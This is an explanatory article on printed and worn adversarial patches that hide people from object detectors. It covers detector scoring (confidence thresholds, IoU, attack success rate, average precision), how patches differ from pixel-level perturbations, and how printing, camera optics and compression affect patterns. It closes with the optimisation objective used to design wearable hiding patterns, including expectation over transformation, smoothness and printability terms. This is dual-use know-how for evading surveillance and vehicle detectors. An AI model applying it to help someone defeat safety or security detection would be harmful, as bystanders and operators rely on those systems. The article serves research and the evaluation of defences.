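# Printed and worn adversarial patches, and why image compression and denoising do not stop them

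## Person detectors and how an attack on them is scored

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition system fail when the pattern comes into a camera's view. In the best-known version, a person wears or carries the pattern to stop a detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around objects in an image, from marking the wearer as a person. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé published the first patch of this sort in 2019. Later designers have spread such patterns over whole garments. Patches are one kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. Many adversarial examples are faint changes to an image file. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes digital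 attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which change the object or interfere with the lens beforehand.

Person detection and face recognition are different tasks, although popular accounts often present patterned clothing as protection against face recognition. A person detector outputs a rectangle around each person it finds, with a confidence score but no name. A face-recognition system compares a face with the faces of known people. Wei and colleagues divide attacks on face recognition into dodging, where the system fails to recognise the wearer, and impersonation, where it identifies the wearer as a particular other person. These attacks usually use glasses frames, hats, stickers or makeup. A shirt that defeats a person detector leaves the face visible, so it would interfere with face recognition only if the system searched for faces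 solely inside a person detector's boxes.

### From a camera frame to a box

YOLO26 is a convenient detector to follow, because its makers have documented it well and because Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. (They work for Ultralytics, the company that develops it.)

Suppose a CCTV camera delivers a frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. According to the Ultralytics documentation, the company's software by default scales the frame to fit within 640 × 640 pixels and pads it where necessary. This shrinks everything by a factor of three, so a person 300 pixels tall in the original frame is 100 pixels tall in the network's input.

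The network then produces a long list of candidate boxes, most of them useless. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each candidate by its coordinates, an objectness score for whether the box holds any object, and a score for each class of object the model can detect. The confidence that a box holds a person is the objectness score multiplied by the "person" score, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72.

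Next, the detector discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. The default in Ultralytics is 0.25. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more people. Several surviving candidates usually cover the same person, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps only the most confident box among those that overlap heavily. The remaining boxes are the detector's output.

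Faster R-CNN, an older detector that still appears in many patch studies, works in two stages. It first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies them, while YOLO does both in one pass. Detectors descended from DETR, a transformer-based design from 2020, learn to give one box per object, so they don't need a step for removing duplicates. YOLO26 has an optional mode that also skips this step. All of these detectors attach a confidence score to each box.

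A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is present. The pattern only has to bring the confidence below the threshold, without making the wearer look like something else. With a threshold of 0.5, the candidate above disappears if its objectness falls from 0.9 to 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48. The network still computes a box, perhaps in exactly the right place, but no alarm or person-counter receives it. Many candidates cover the same body, so if the highest-scoring one falls below the threshold, the next may still pass. The usual method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, therefore lowers the highest score among all the boxes.

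Some newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written request, such as "locate the person", and return coordinates without a confidence score. An attack on them therefore cannot work by pushing the score below a threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared five small models of this kind with six detectors, adding the patches to the images digitally. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, returned a box for every attacked image. The attack succeeded on 20.1% of the images, each time because the box was in the wrong place, usually on neither the person nor the patch. Liang and colleagues regard a misplaced box as more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system has no way to detect the error. They are surely right about a robot that steers by the box, but a misplaced box still sets off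 an alarm that only checks whether anybody is in the frame.

### Overlap and the attack success rate

Before anyone can say that an attack worked, there has to be a rule for what counts as finding the person. Evaluators begin with a ground-truth box, typically one that a human annotator has drawn around the person, and measure how well the detector's box matches it. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

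IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box covers only its upper half, the boxes share 10,000 of the 20,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.5. In most studies, a detection counts only if its IoU is at least about 0.5. A slightly shorter box would therefore count as a miss, even though it contains the person's head and chest.

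The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images or frames in which the attack works. Zhang and colleagues use a typical rule for clothing, counting the attack as successful in a frame if the detector draws no "person" box that has both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. Suppose a camera films someone in a patterned shirt for 100 frames, and the detector draws a well-placed box in every frame, with a confidence of 0.7 in 20 frames and 0.4 in the other 80. The ASR is 80% at a confidence threshold of 0.5, because those 80 frames contain no valid person box, but it falls to zero at the Ultralytics default of 0.25.

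Real detectors show the same effect, to very different degrees. Liang and colleagues scored a fixed patch for each model at several thresholds. Against Grounding DINO Tiny, which detects whatever a text prompt names, the success rate rose from 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. Against YOLO11s, it rose only from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. The first patch seems to have mostly lowered the detector's scores, while the second seems to have brought them close to zero. A single figure at a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 would have hidden this difference. Published studies use different thresholds. Among recent work on clothing, *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) uses 0.3, while *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) uses 0.7, which makes it much easier for an attack to count as a success.

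The overlap rule can matter as much. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier clothing pattern, AdvTexture, on Faster R-CNN, keeping the confidence threshold at 0.5 and changing only the IoU a box needed to count.

| IoU required for a detection | ASR of AdvTexture on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.12% |
| 0.1 | 12.08% |
| 0.3 | 37.22% |
| 0.5 | 62.20% |

So in roughly half the test cases, the detector put a confident person box on or near the wearer, but the strictest rule counted this as a miss because the box fit poorly. The pattern spoiled the fit of the box more often than it hid the person.

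An ASR also needs a baseline, since detectors miss some people in ordinary clothes and any large, busy pattern covers up some of the body. In the simulated part of the thermal-image study, the detector missed 4.65% of figures in ordinary clothing, 38.19% of those in a random pattern and 86.38% of those in the optimised one. The last number alone would overstate the effect of optimisation, because a random pattern also causes many misses. Two corrections are common. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) counts only objects that the detector found in the unaltered image. If 10 of the 80 missed frames in the example above would have been misses anyway, the corrected rate is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Liang and colleagues go further and count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey square the size of the patch, which excludes misses that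 covering the body would cause by itself. All their figures above use this stricter count.

Finally, an attack can hide a person in most frames of a video and still not prevent an alarm. The person in the example goes undetected in 80 frames but is detected in 20, so an alarm that needs only one detection would go off. The sequence-level clothing study therefore reports both the share of missed frames and the share of whole videos in which the detector never finds the person.

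### Average precision, and why it can disagree

Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy on one class over all confidence thresholds, and a successful hiding attack should lower it. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real people that it finds. To compute AP, an evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes in the test set by confidence, works down the list, and records precision and recall at each step. AP is the area under the resulting curve. Many papers report mAP, the mean of AP over object classes, several IoU thresholds, or both.

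Scores affect AP only through the order in which they rank the boxes. If the detector draws no false boxes in the earlier example of 100 frames, with 20 boxes at 0.7 and 80 at 0.4, then every box is correct and every person is found once the low-scoring boxes are counted. The AP is therefore 100%, even though the attack has an ASR of 80%. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) raised this objection to AP early on, noting that an attack can push the true boxes below the working threshold without changing the AP, so long as their ranking stays the same.

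Software settings widen the gap. A copy of the Ultralytics settings file on Hugging Face gives a default confidence threshold of 0.25 for ordinary use and 0.001 for validation, the mode that computes AP. AP therefore counts boxes that a deployed detector would discard. Some attack papers also apply a cut-off to AP. *DynamicPAE* (2024) reports AP twice, ignoring boxes below 50% confidence and then only those below 1%. In the example, AP would be 20% with the 50% cut-off and 100% with the 1% cut-off.

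AP can also be low when the ASR is zero. Suppose a different pattern leaves a well-placed box on the person in all 100 frames, at a confidence of 0.6, but makes the detector draw three false boxes per frame at 0.9. The pattern hides nobody, so the ASR is zero. But the 300 false boxes rank above the 100 true ones, so precision never rises above 100 out of 400, and the AP cannot exceed 25%. *BadDet+* (2026) reports a measured case, though the attack was a backdoor, which corrupts the detector during training, rather than a worn pattern. An earlier backdoor method lowered the FCOS detector's mAP to 4.89%, which would suggest that it missed almost everything, but only 28.65% of the objects had disappeared from its detections.

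Cao and colleagues found that a patch sometimes breaks one good box into several fragments, each too small to match the true box. The fragments count as false detections and the person counts as missed, so mAP drops almost to zero even though every person is still at least partly detected. ASR with an IoU threshold of 0.5 also overstates the attack's success, since a car would still brake for a fragment. They propose a stricter measure that counts an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box at all. In their test, a patch made on YOLOv2 with an existing method, T-SEA, and applied to YOLOv3 scored 52.28% on ordinary ASR and 36.16% on the stricter measure.

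For a hiding attack, the most practical measure is the ASR at the threshold the operator actually uses. AP is still useful for comparing detectors without picking a threshold, and it includes false alarms, which ASR does not include. But one can't be converted into the other, and many papers, including Zhang and colleagues', report AP for simulated tests and ASR for filmed ones.

### What the attacker knows

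In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change to each part of the pattern would affect the detector's score. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the worst case for the defender. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The attacker can send the system many trial images and observe its outputs, but this uses a lot of resources and, as Cao and colleagues note, is likely to raise an alarm. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which means optimising the pattern on a different model and relying on the target to make similar mistakes. The patch can be much less effective on the target. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a T-SEA patch made on the small detector YOLOv3-tiny had an ASR of 85.28% on that detector and 25.20%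 on YOLOv4.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about any defence. A preprocessing defence alters the image before it reaches the detector, for instance by JPEG compression or noise removal; other defences change the detector itself. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, usually by optimising the pattern against the whole defended system. Zhang and colleagues filmed clothing in front of a detector that its developers had hardened by training it on attacked images. Clothes optimised against the ordinary detector succeeded in 5.47% of frames, and clothes optimised against the hardened one succeeded in 76.56%. A low success rate against a defended detector is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, unless the attacker knew about it.

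## How a printed patch differs from a perturbation in an image file

Both attacks exploit the same weakness in image models, but a bounded perturbation alters every pixel slightly, while a patch completely replaces one region of the image.

### Two definitions

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and each number lies between 0 and 255. If x stands for the whole grid, an attacker who uses a bounded perturbation gives the model

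x + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε in every entry

Here δ (delta) is a second grid of the same size, containing the amount the attacker adds to or subtracts from each number. The limit ε (epsilon) is the most that any number may change. With ε = 8, a red value of 90 can become anything from 82 to 98. Papers often write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Some papers limit the total change instead, but a limit on each pixel is most common.

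An attacker who uses a patch gives the model

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m is a grid with ones where the patch covers the image and zeros elsewhere. The grid p holds the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids entry by entry. The formula keeps the original image where m is 0 and replaces it with the pattern where m is 1. There is no ε, so the red value of 90 can become 0 or 255, but the attacker can't change anything outside the mask.

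An attack can limit how much each pixel changes, which pixels change, or both. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), for instance, adds faint noise only inside a mask. A patch, in the usual sense, limits only which pixels change.

### The size of the change

Take an image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, a classifier that many early studies attacked. One attacker changes every pixel by 8 levels. Another covers a square of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and changes each pixel there by 100 levels. For one colour channel, the totals are:

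| | 8 levels everywhere | 100 levels in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 89,401 | 1,764 |
| Change at each of those pixels | 8 | 100 |
| Sum of the changes | 715,208 | 176,400 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 5.7 million | 17.6 million |

The patch's local change is about 12 times larger than that of the perturbation in the image file. Its total squared change, or energy, is about 3 times larger, even though 98% of the image is unchanged. The two energies would be equal if the patch changed its pixels by about 57 levels, but a black patch on a white wall changes them by up to 255. The concentration of the patch's change in a small area is part of the reason JPEG compression affects the two attacks differently.

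A patch's greater energy does not make it a better attack on an image file. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) put a separately optimised 42 × 42 patch near the edge of each of 50,000 images, and the accuracy of Inception v3 fell from 75.6% to 11%. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reduced the same model's accuracy to zero on 102 images with a perturbation of at most 8 levels. The comparison is rough because the test sets and methods differ, but an attacker who can edit the file has little need for a patch.

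### The origin of patches

Attackers had used large local changes before anyone called them patches. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition systems with printed glasses frames. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that this attack could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. The frames were made for one person's face, seen from a fixed angle.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a pattern that would work in almost any scene. They placed a trial pattern on many photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the classifier's average score for a class they had chosen. In symbols, they looked for the pattern p that maximises

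E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the pattern and places it at location l in image x. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class ŷ, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. This formula is an early use of expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to prepare a pattern for varying conditions.

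Their best-known pattern targeted the class "toaster". The VGG16 classifier identified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker of the pattern on the table, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. They also made camouflaged patches, including some whose pixels had to stay within ε of a chosen picture.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) published a similar attack in *LaVAN* (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise") a few weeks later. They observed that a Brown-type patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. Their own patches covered only 2% of the image and avoided the main object, but they never printed them. Some also used values outside the normal pixel range, which no printer could reproduce.

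They first optimised a patch for one image and one position. When they shifted it by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence. They then optimised patches over random images and positions. With ordinary pixel values, these patches removed the correct label in 78.9% of tests on new images. A designer therefore has to optimise a patch to tolerate movement, even if the patch is large and bright.

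The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argued that a classifier, which must give a single label to a picture of several things, learns to detect the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to find a toaster where the patch was and to process the rest of the scene normally. Karmon and colleagues calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and found many of them outside the patch. This is only indirect evidence about the cause of the error, since the pixels that would correct it need not be the ones that caused it. But what Brown and colleagues expected of detectors does not apply to patches optimised for hiding, such as the 2019 person patch, which affect the detector's response to the body around them.

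### Access, alignment and visibility

An attacker needs access to the image data to add a bounded perturbation to a CCTV frame, for instance by breaking into the recorder. Doing this physically would mean altering everything in the camera's view, which *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) calls unrealistic. Someone wearing a shirt printed with an adversarial patch alters only the shirt and needs no access to the system.

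The shirt's pattern then has to pass through the lens, the sensor, the camera's video compression and the detector's resizing. An attacker who edits the pixel values just before they enter the model avoids all these steps.

An attacker with a file usually computes δ for that particular image, while a printed pattern has to work on thousands of frames that the camera has not yet taken. However, some perturbations in image files are universal, meaning that the same δ works on many images.

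Alignment is a larger obstacle. An attacker editing an image file chooses exactly which pixel gets each change. In the earlier CCTV example, a person was 100 pixels tall in the network's input. If that person is 170 cm tall, each pixel covers 1.7 cm, so a slight sway moves the shirt's pattern by a whole pixel. A one-pixel shift was enough to defeat the first version of LaVAN.

The limit ε is meant to keep a perturbation inconspicuous. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at or below 16 levels in their printing tests because people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. A patch is obvious, but Brown and colleagues thought this mattered little because many systems run without a person checking each image, and because people who notice a patch may take it for art. Their argument is good for unattended cameras but weaker where a guard watches the screen.

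### Hard cases

Researchers often paste patches into image files digitally, because printing and filming take much longer. The pattern is unrestricted, but the patch is aligned exactly and doesn't have to pass through a camera, so the results can overstate what a printed copy would do. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested this in a driving simulator in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. An unrestricted patch optimised without the simulator's rendering of light and surroundings lowered a detector's average precision only from about 44% to 38.7%. When they included the rendering in the optimisation, average precision fell to zero.

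A faint, bounded perturbation can also be printed and photographed, so a physical attack does not necessarily use a patch. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out automatically. With the perturbation bounded at ε = 16, a crude one-step attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 36% on both the files and the photographs. A finer, multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photographs, compared with 71% for unaltered pictures.

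An attacker can recover much of that loss by including the printer and camera in the optimisation. Xu and colleagues tested this on six pictures with a limit of 4 levels. When they optimised the perturbation on the files alone, the classifier still got three of the six right after printing. It got none right when they printed and photographed the pictures at each step and adjusted the perturbation to the result. The sample is very small, but it shows that faint perturbations can survive being photographed.

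The largest test gave mixed results. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. In the image files, a perturbation of at most 16 levels reduced two of their four classifiers to zero accuracy, but after printing, scanning and denoising, both classified every attacked bubble correctly. The other two were 50% accurate on the files and only 54% and 58% accurate after the same steps.

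In all three experiments, conditions were easier for the attacker than they would be on a street. The altered picture filled the model's whole input, and software or a flatbed scanner aligned it. Even so, Xu and colleagues suspected that imperfect cropping had weakened their attack.

Some people add a faint protective perturbation to their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition or image-editing models will fail on them. *Fawkes* (2020) was an early tool for this. The perturbation is bounded and stored in a file, but other people's equipment processes the image afterwards, as it does with a patch printed on a shirt. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI editors that first shrink a photograph by a factor the photo's owner does not know. A perturbation computed at full size lost about half its effect when the editor halved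 the photo's width and height, and about 70% when it reduced them to a third.

Studies disagree about how much JPEG compression weakens a perturbation in an image file. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) put the loss at 60–80% of the protective signal for earlier methods. They designed a perturbation to survive JPEG, but tested it on only four images. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) found that JPEG made little difference to perturbations of up to 12 levels, but in that test they measured how far the perturbation shifted a model's description of the image and did not check whether later editing failed. A determined opponent can also use methods other than compression. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that simple steps such as upscaling were enough to bypass the popular tools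 artists use.

**A sticker on the lens.** This is a physical attack that leaves the object itself unchanged. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film, which appear in the image as faint blurs. They describe each pixel under a dot as

(1 − α)x + αγ

where γ is the dot's colour and α, between 0 and 1, is its opacity at that pixel. This is the patch formula with a soft mask. Under a black dot with an opacity of 0.3, a pixel value of 200 drops to 140, a change far larger than a typical ε.

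A sticker on the camera lens stays in the same place in every frame, so its maker can control where the pattern appears in the image, which someone wearing a patterned shirt cannot. But the lens blurs away fine patterns, and one design must work for everything the camera sees. In a test on object detectors, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, prevented the detection of 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. The attacker must also be able to reach the lens, as Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume in *Adversarial Camera Patch*. For a CCTV operator, this attack is therefore closer to camera tampering than to a patch worn by a passer-by.

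**A whole patterned garment.** Adversarial clothing fits the patch formula, with a mask that covers all the visible fabric. If the clothes of the person in the CCTV example cover 30 × 60 pixels of a 640 × 640 input, the mask covers most of the person but only 0.4% of the image, much less than LaVAN's 2%. A pattern's share of the body is therefore more informative than its share of the image.

The formula is also harder to apply because the mask and the pattern change from frame to frame. An arm hides part of the print, a fold brings two distant parts together, or the wearer turns and the camera sees the back instead of the front. Designers of adversarial clothing therefore explicitly model pose and how cloth deforms, as *AdvScene* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. The wearer chooses only the print, while the pose, the light and the camera determine which pixels m selects in each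 frame and what values p has there.

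## What a pattern must survive between the printer and the detector

An adversarial pattern starts as an image file, perhaps 300 × 300 pixels, in which each pixel can be any colour a screen can show. A printer puts the pattern on cloth, and someone wears the cloth while moving. A camera then films the wearer and compresses the video, and the detector's software shrinks each frame. Most of these steps remove fine detail, and several also weaken colour and contrast.

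### Ink, cloth and light

No printer can reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the gap for one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4 on a scale where people barely notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. Errors this large can obscure a faint perturbation, and Xu and colleagues found that distortion from printing was the main obstacle to theirs. A patch whose neighbouring areas differ by 100 levels, however, keeps most of its contrast.

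Once the print is on a body, its apparent shape depends on folds, pose and viewing angle. A flat print seen from 60° to one side appears half as wide as it does from straight ahead. Shrestha and colleagues simulated decals on vehicle roofs, seen from the air, and tested them mainly against segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one such model, the ASR fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10° of directly overhead to zero beyond 60°. The clothes that Zhang and colleagues filmed were least effective against most defended detectors when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera captured only a small area of the pattern.

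Changes in light seem to matter less. Kurakin and colleagues applied one type of change at a time to 1,000 attacked image files. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks for two of their three methods, and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% for the multi-step methods. Blur removes the differences between neighbouring areas, which remain when the whole picture is dimmed. A shadow across half a shirt disrupts the pattern more than a uniform change in brightness does. Still, in the decal simulation, success rates stayed between 10.8% and 17.4% from evening to morning light, varying far less than they did with angle or distance.

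### Lens, sensor and video

Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, describe what happens inside the camera. The lens spreads each point of light over a small spot. Behind it, a mosaic of colour filters covers the sensor, so each site on the sensor measures only red, green or blue. The site converts light into electrons, and heat and electronics add some of their own. The camera then amplifies the total and rounds it to a digital value:

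I = b + n + κ · min(e_max, e_light + e_noise)

Here e_light and e_noise are the electrons from light and from noise, e_max is the most electrons the site can hold, κ is the amplification, n is a small rounding error and b is the value the camera records in complete darkness. In bright sun, the white and pale yellow parts of a print may both reach e_max, so the difference between them disappears. In dim light e_light is small, so noise makes up more of the signal, and amplification raises the light and the noise together.

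A processor in the camera then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, corrects the colour balance, removes noise and sharpens the result. Manufacturers keep these steps secret, so they are hard for an attacker to model exactly. According to Zhang, Dong and Heide, designers of physical attacks typically assume that the camera leaves the pattern unaltered. This assumption is reasonable for large blocks of colour but not for fine texture.

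A network camera usually compresses its video with methods related to JPEG's before sending it, which removes more fine detail. Many video formats also store colour at half the resolution of brightness.

### How many pixels are left

Suppose a CCTV frame is 1,920 pixels wide and shows a scene 20 metres wide. Each metre then covers 96 pixels, and a print 40 cm wide covers about 38. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, each metre covers 32 pixels and the print covers about 13.

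The designer's file had 90,000 pixels, but the print takes up only about 13 × 13, or 169, pixels in the image the detector receives. Each of these averages more than 500 pixels of the file and covers a patch of cloth about 3 cm across, so a check of black and white squares 1 cm wide becomes nearly uniform grey. A pair of stripes, one dark and one light, needs at least two pixels, so at most six pairs fit side by side, and fewer if the stripes do not line up with the pixels. At this distance, only coarse structure, such as broad bands and blocks of colour, can affect the detector.

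If the same camera showed a scene only 5 metres wide, the print would cover about 51 pixels after the image was shrunk, and stripes less than 1 cm wide could survive. A pattern that depends on such fine detail may work close to a doorway camera but fail when viewed from across a car park.

Shrestha and colleagues express the loss as the number of pattern pixels that fall within one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

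R is the number of pixels across the pattern, s is its printed width in metres, and g is the width of the scene, in metres, that one image pixel covers. For the shirt above, ρ is 300 × 0.031 / 0.4, or about 23, and for their 2-metre decal it was about 7 at the distance they designed for. They blurred the decal to match before adding it to each training image, so that the optimisation could not rely on detail the camera would lose. Even so, when seen from almost directly above, the decal succeeded in 69.1% of cases at heights of 19–30 metres and in 3.6% at 50–63 metres.

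### The dispute over viewpoint

In 2016 and 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any adversarial pattern could survive these changes. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. They also measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks on the original files that stopped working after this process.

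| Largest change per pixel (ε) | One-step attack | Multi-step attack | Multi-step attack aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the test with images that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing. At ε = 16, the destruction rate of the ordinary multi-step attack rose from 40.4% to 60%. They argued that these attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy.

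They had held the phone roughly straight above the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. They attacked photographs of stop signs, using changes of up to 51 levels in the one-step version, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a multi-step attack on the YOLO detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over many frames. They argued that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical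 impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

This conclusion was stronger than the experiment justified. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs, so the comparison there rests on few images. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that much of their attack's optimisation targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign. One of their own results was also evidence against the conclusion. When they used the one-step attack on a classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to a coarser perturbation, which remained visible from further away. Most importantly, they optimised every perturbation for a single view, so they showed only that a pattern fails under conditions its designer did not account for.

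OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. It confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging an attacked picture of a cat by 0.2% defeated the attack. But it also presented a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier labeled as a monitor or a desktop computer from a range of distances and angles.

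Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general form of EOT, the method behind the toaster sticker. Instead of optimising for one view, the designer chooses a range of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size, changes of light and added noise, and maximises

E[log Pr(ŷ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

The first term is the same kind of average as in the sticker's formula, but for a whole altered image x′ instead of a patch. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original x, where d measures the visible difference and λ sets how much that difference counts. Software estimates the averages by drawing a few random transformations at each step.

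Suppose a person detector scores someone in plain clothes at 0.9. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 in one position but has no effect in nine others, for an average of 0.82. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all ten, for an average of 0.4. An attacker optimising for the single position would choose A. An attacker using EOT, which minimises the average score, would choose B, which hides the wearer in every position if the detector's threshold is 0.5.

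Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images in this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the intended wrong class 96.4% of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised to be classified as a rifle. They included random colour errors among the transformations because their printer's colours varied from one print to the next. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier chose rifle in 82, another wrong class in 16 and turtle in 2. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs.

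This answered Lu and colleagues' question for classifiers. Members of the same group answered it for detectors a few months later. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical objects that fooled Faster R-CNN and YOLO, though only with large perturbations.

The sceptics are still right that a pattern needs larger changes to survive varied conditions. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. This makes it harder to keep the change invisible, whereas a patch has no limit on colour and can include the larger changes. But a patch also becomes less effective when it has to work in more conditions. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised an unrestricted decal separately for each of 24 frames, it made a segmentation model lose 47% of the vehicle's visible pixels outside the decal. A single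 decal for all vehicles, heights and positions made the model lose only 6.5% of those pixels.

### The objective for a worn patch

For a hiding attack on a person detector, the designer looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[S(A(p, x, t))] + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

A, x, t and E mean the same as in the toaster sticker formula. S is the highest "person" score among the detector's boxes, so the first term is EOT applied to a detector. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) explains that the 2019 person patch by Thys and colleagues used an objective with these three parts. The weights α and β set how much attack strength the designer will give up for a pattern that is smoother and easier to print.

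TV stands for total variation. It adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours, which *AdvReal* (2025), a method for optimising patterns on clothing, writes as

TV(p) = Σ ( |p(i+1, j) − p(i, j)| + |p(i, j+1) − p(i, j)| )

A row of pixels with the values 0, 255, 0, 255 has a total variation of 765. The row 0, 0, 255, 255 has the same amounts of black and white, but its total variation is 255. Penalising total variation therefore favours broad areas over speckle but still allows sharp edges between those areas. Blur, compression and shrinking also tend to preserve broad areas.

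The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from a list of colours that a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues introduced it in their 2016 work on printed glasses frames. Without it, the optimised pattern may depend on a bright green that the printer turns dull. Shrestha and colleagues point out that most studies use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer, so a low score does not guarantee accurate colours.

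### Models of cloth and bodies

Rotating and resizing a flat square imitates a sign or a sheet of card fairly well, but a shirt also bends. One way to imitate bending is a thin-plate spline, a formula based on how a thin metal sheet flexes. Software shifts a few control points on the pattern by random amounts, and the formula moves everything between them smoothly. The optimisation averages over many such distortions, so it favours patterns that still work when part of the shirt stretches or slides sideways.

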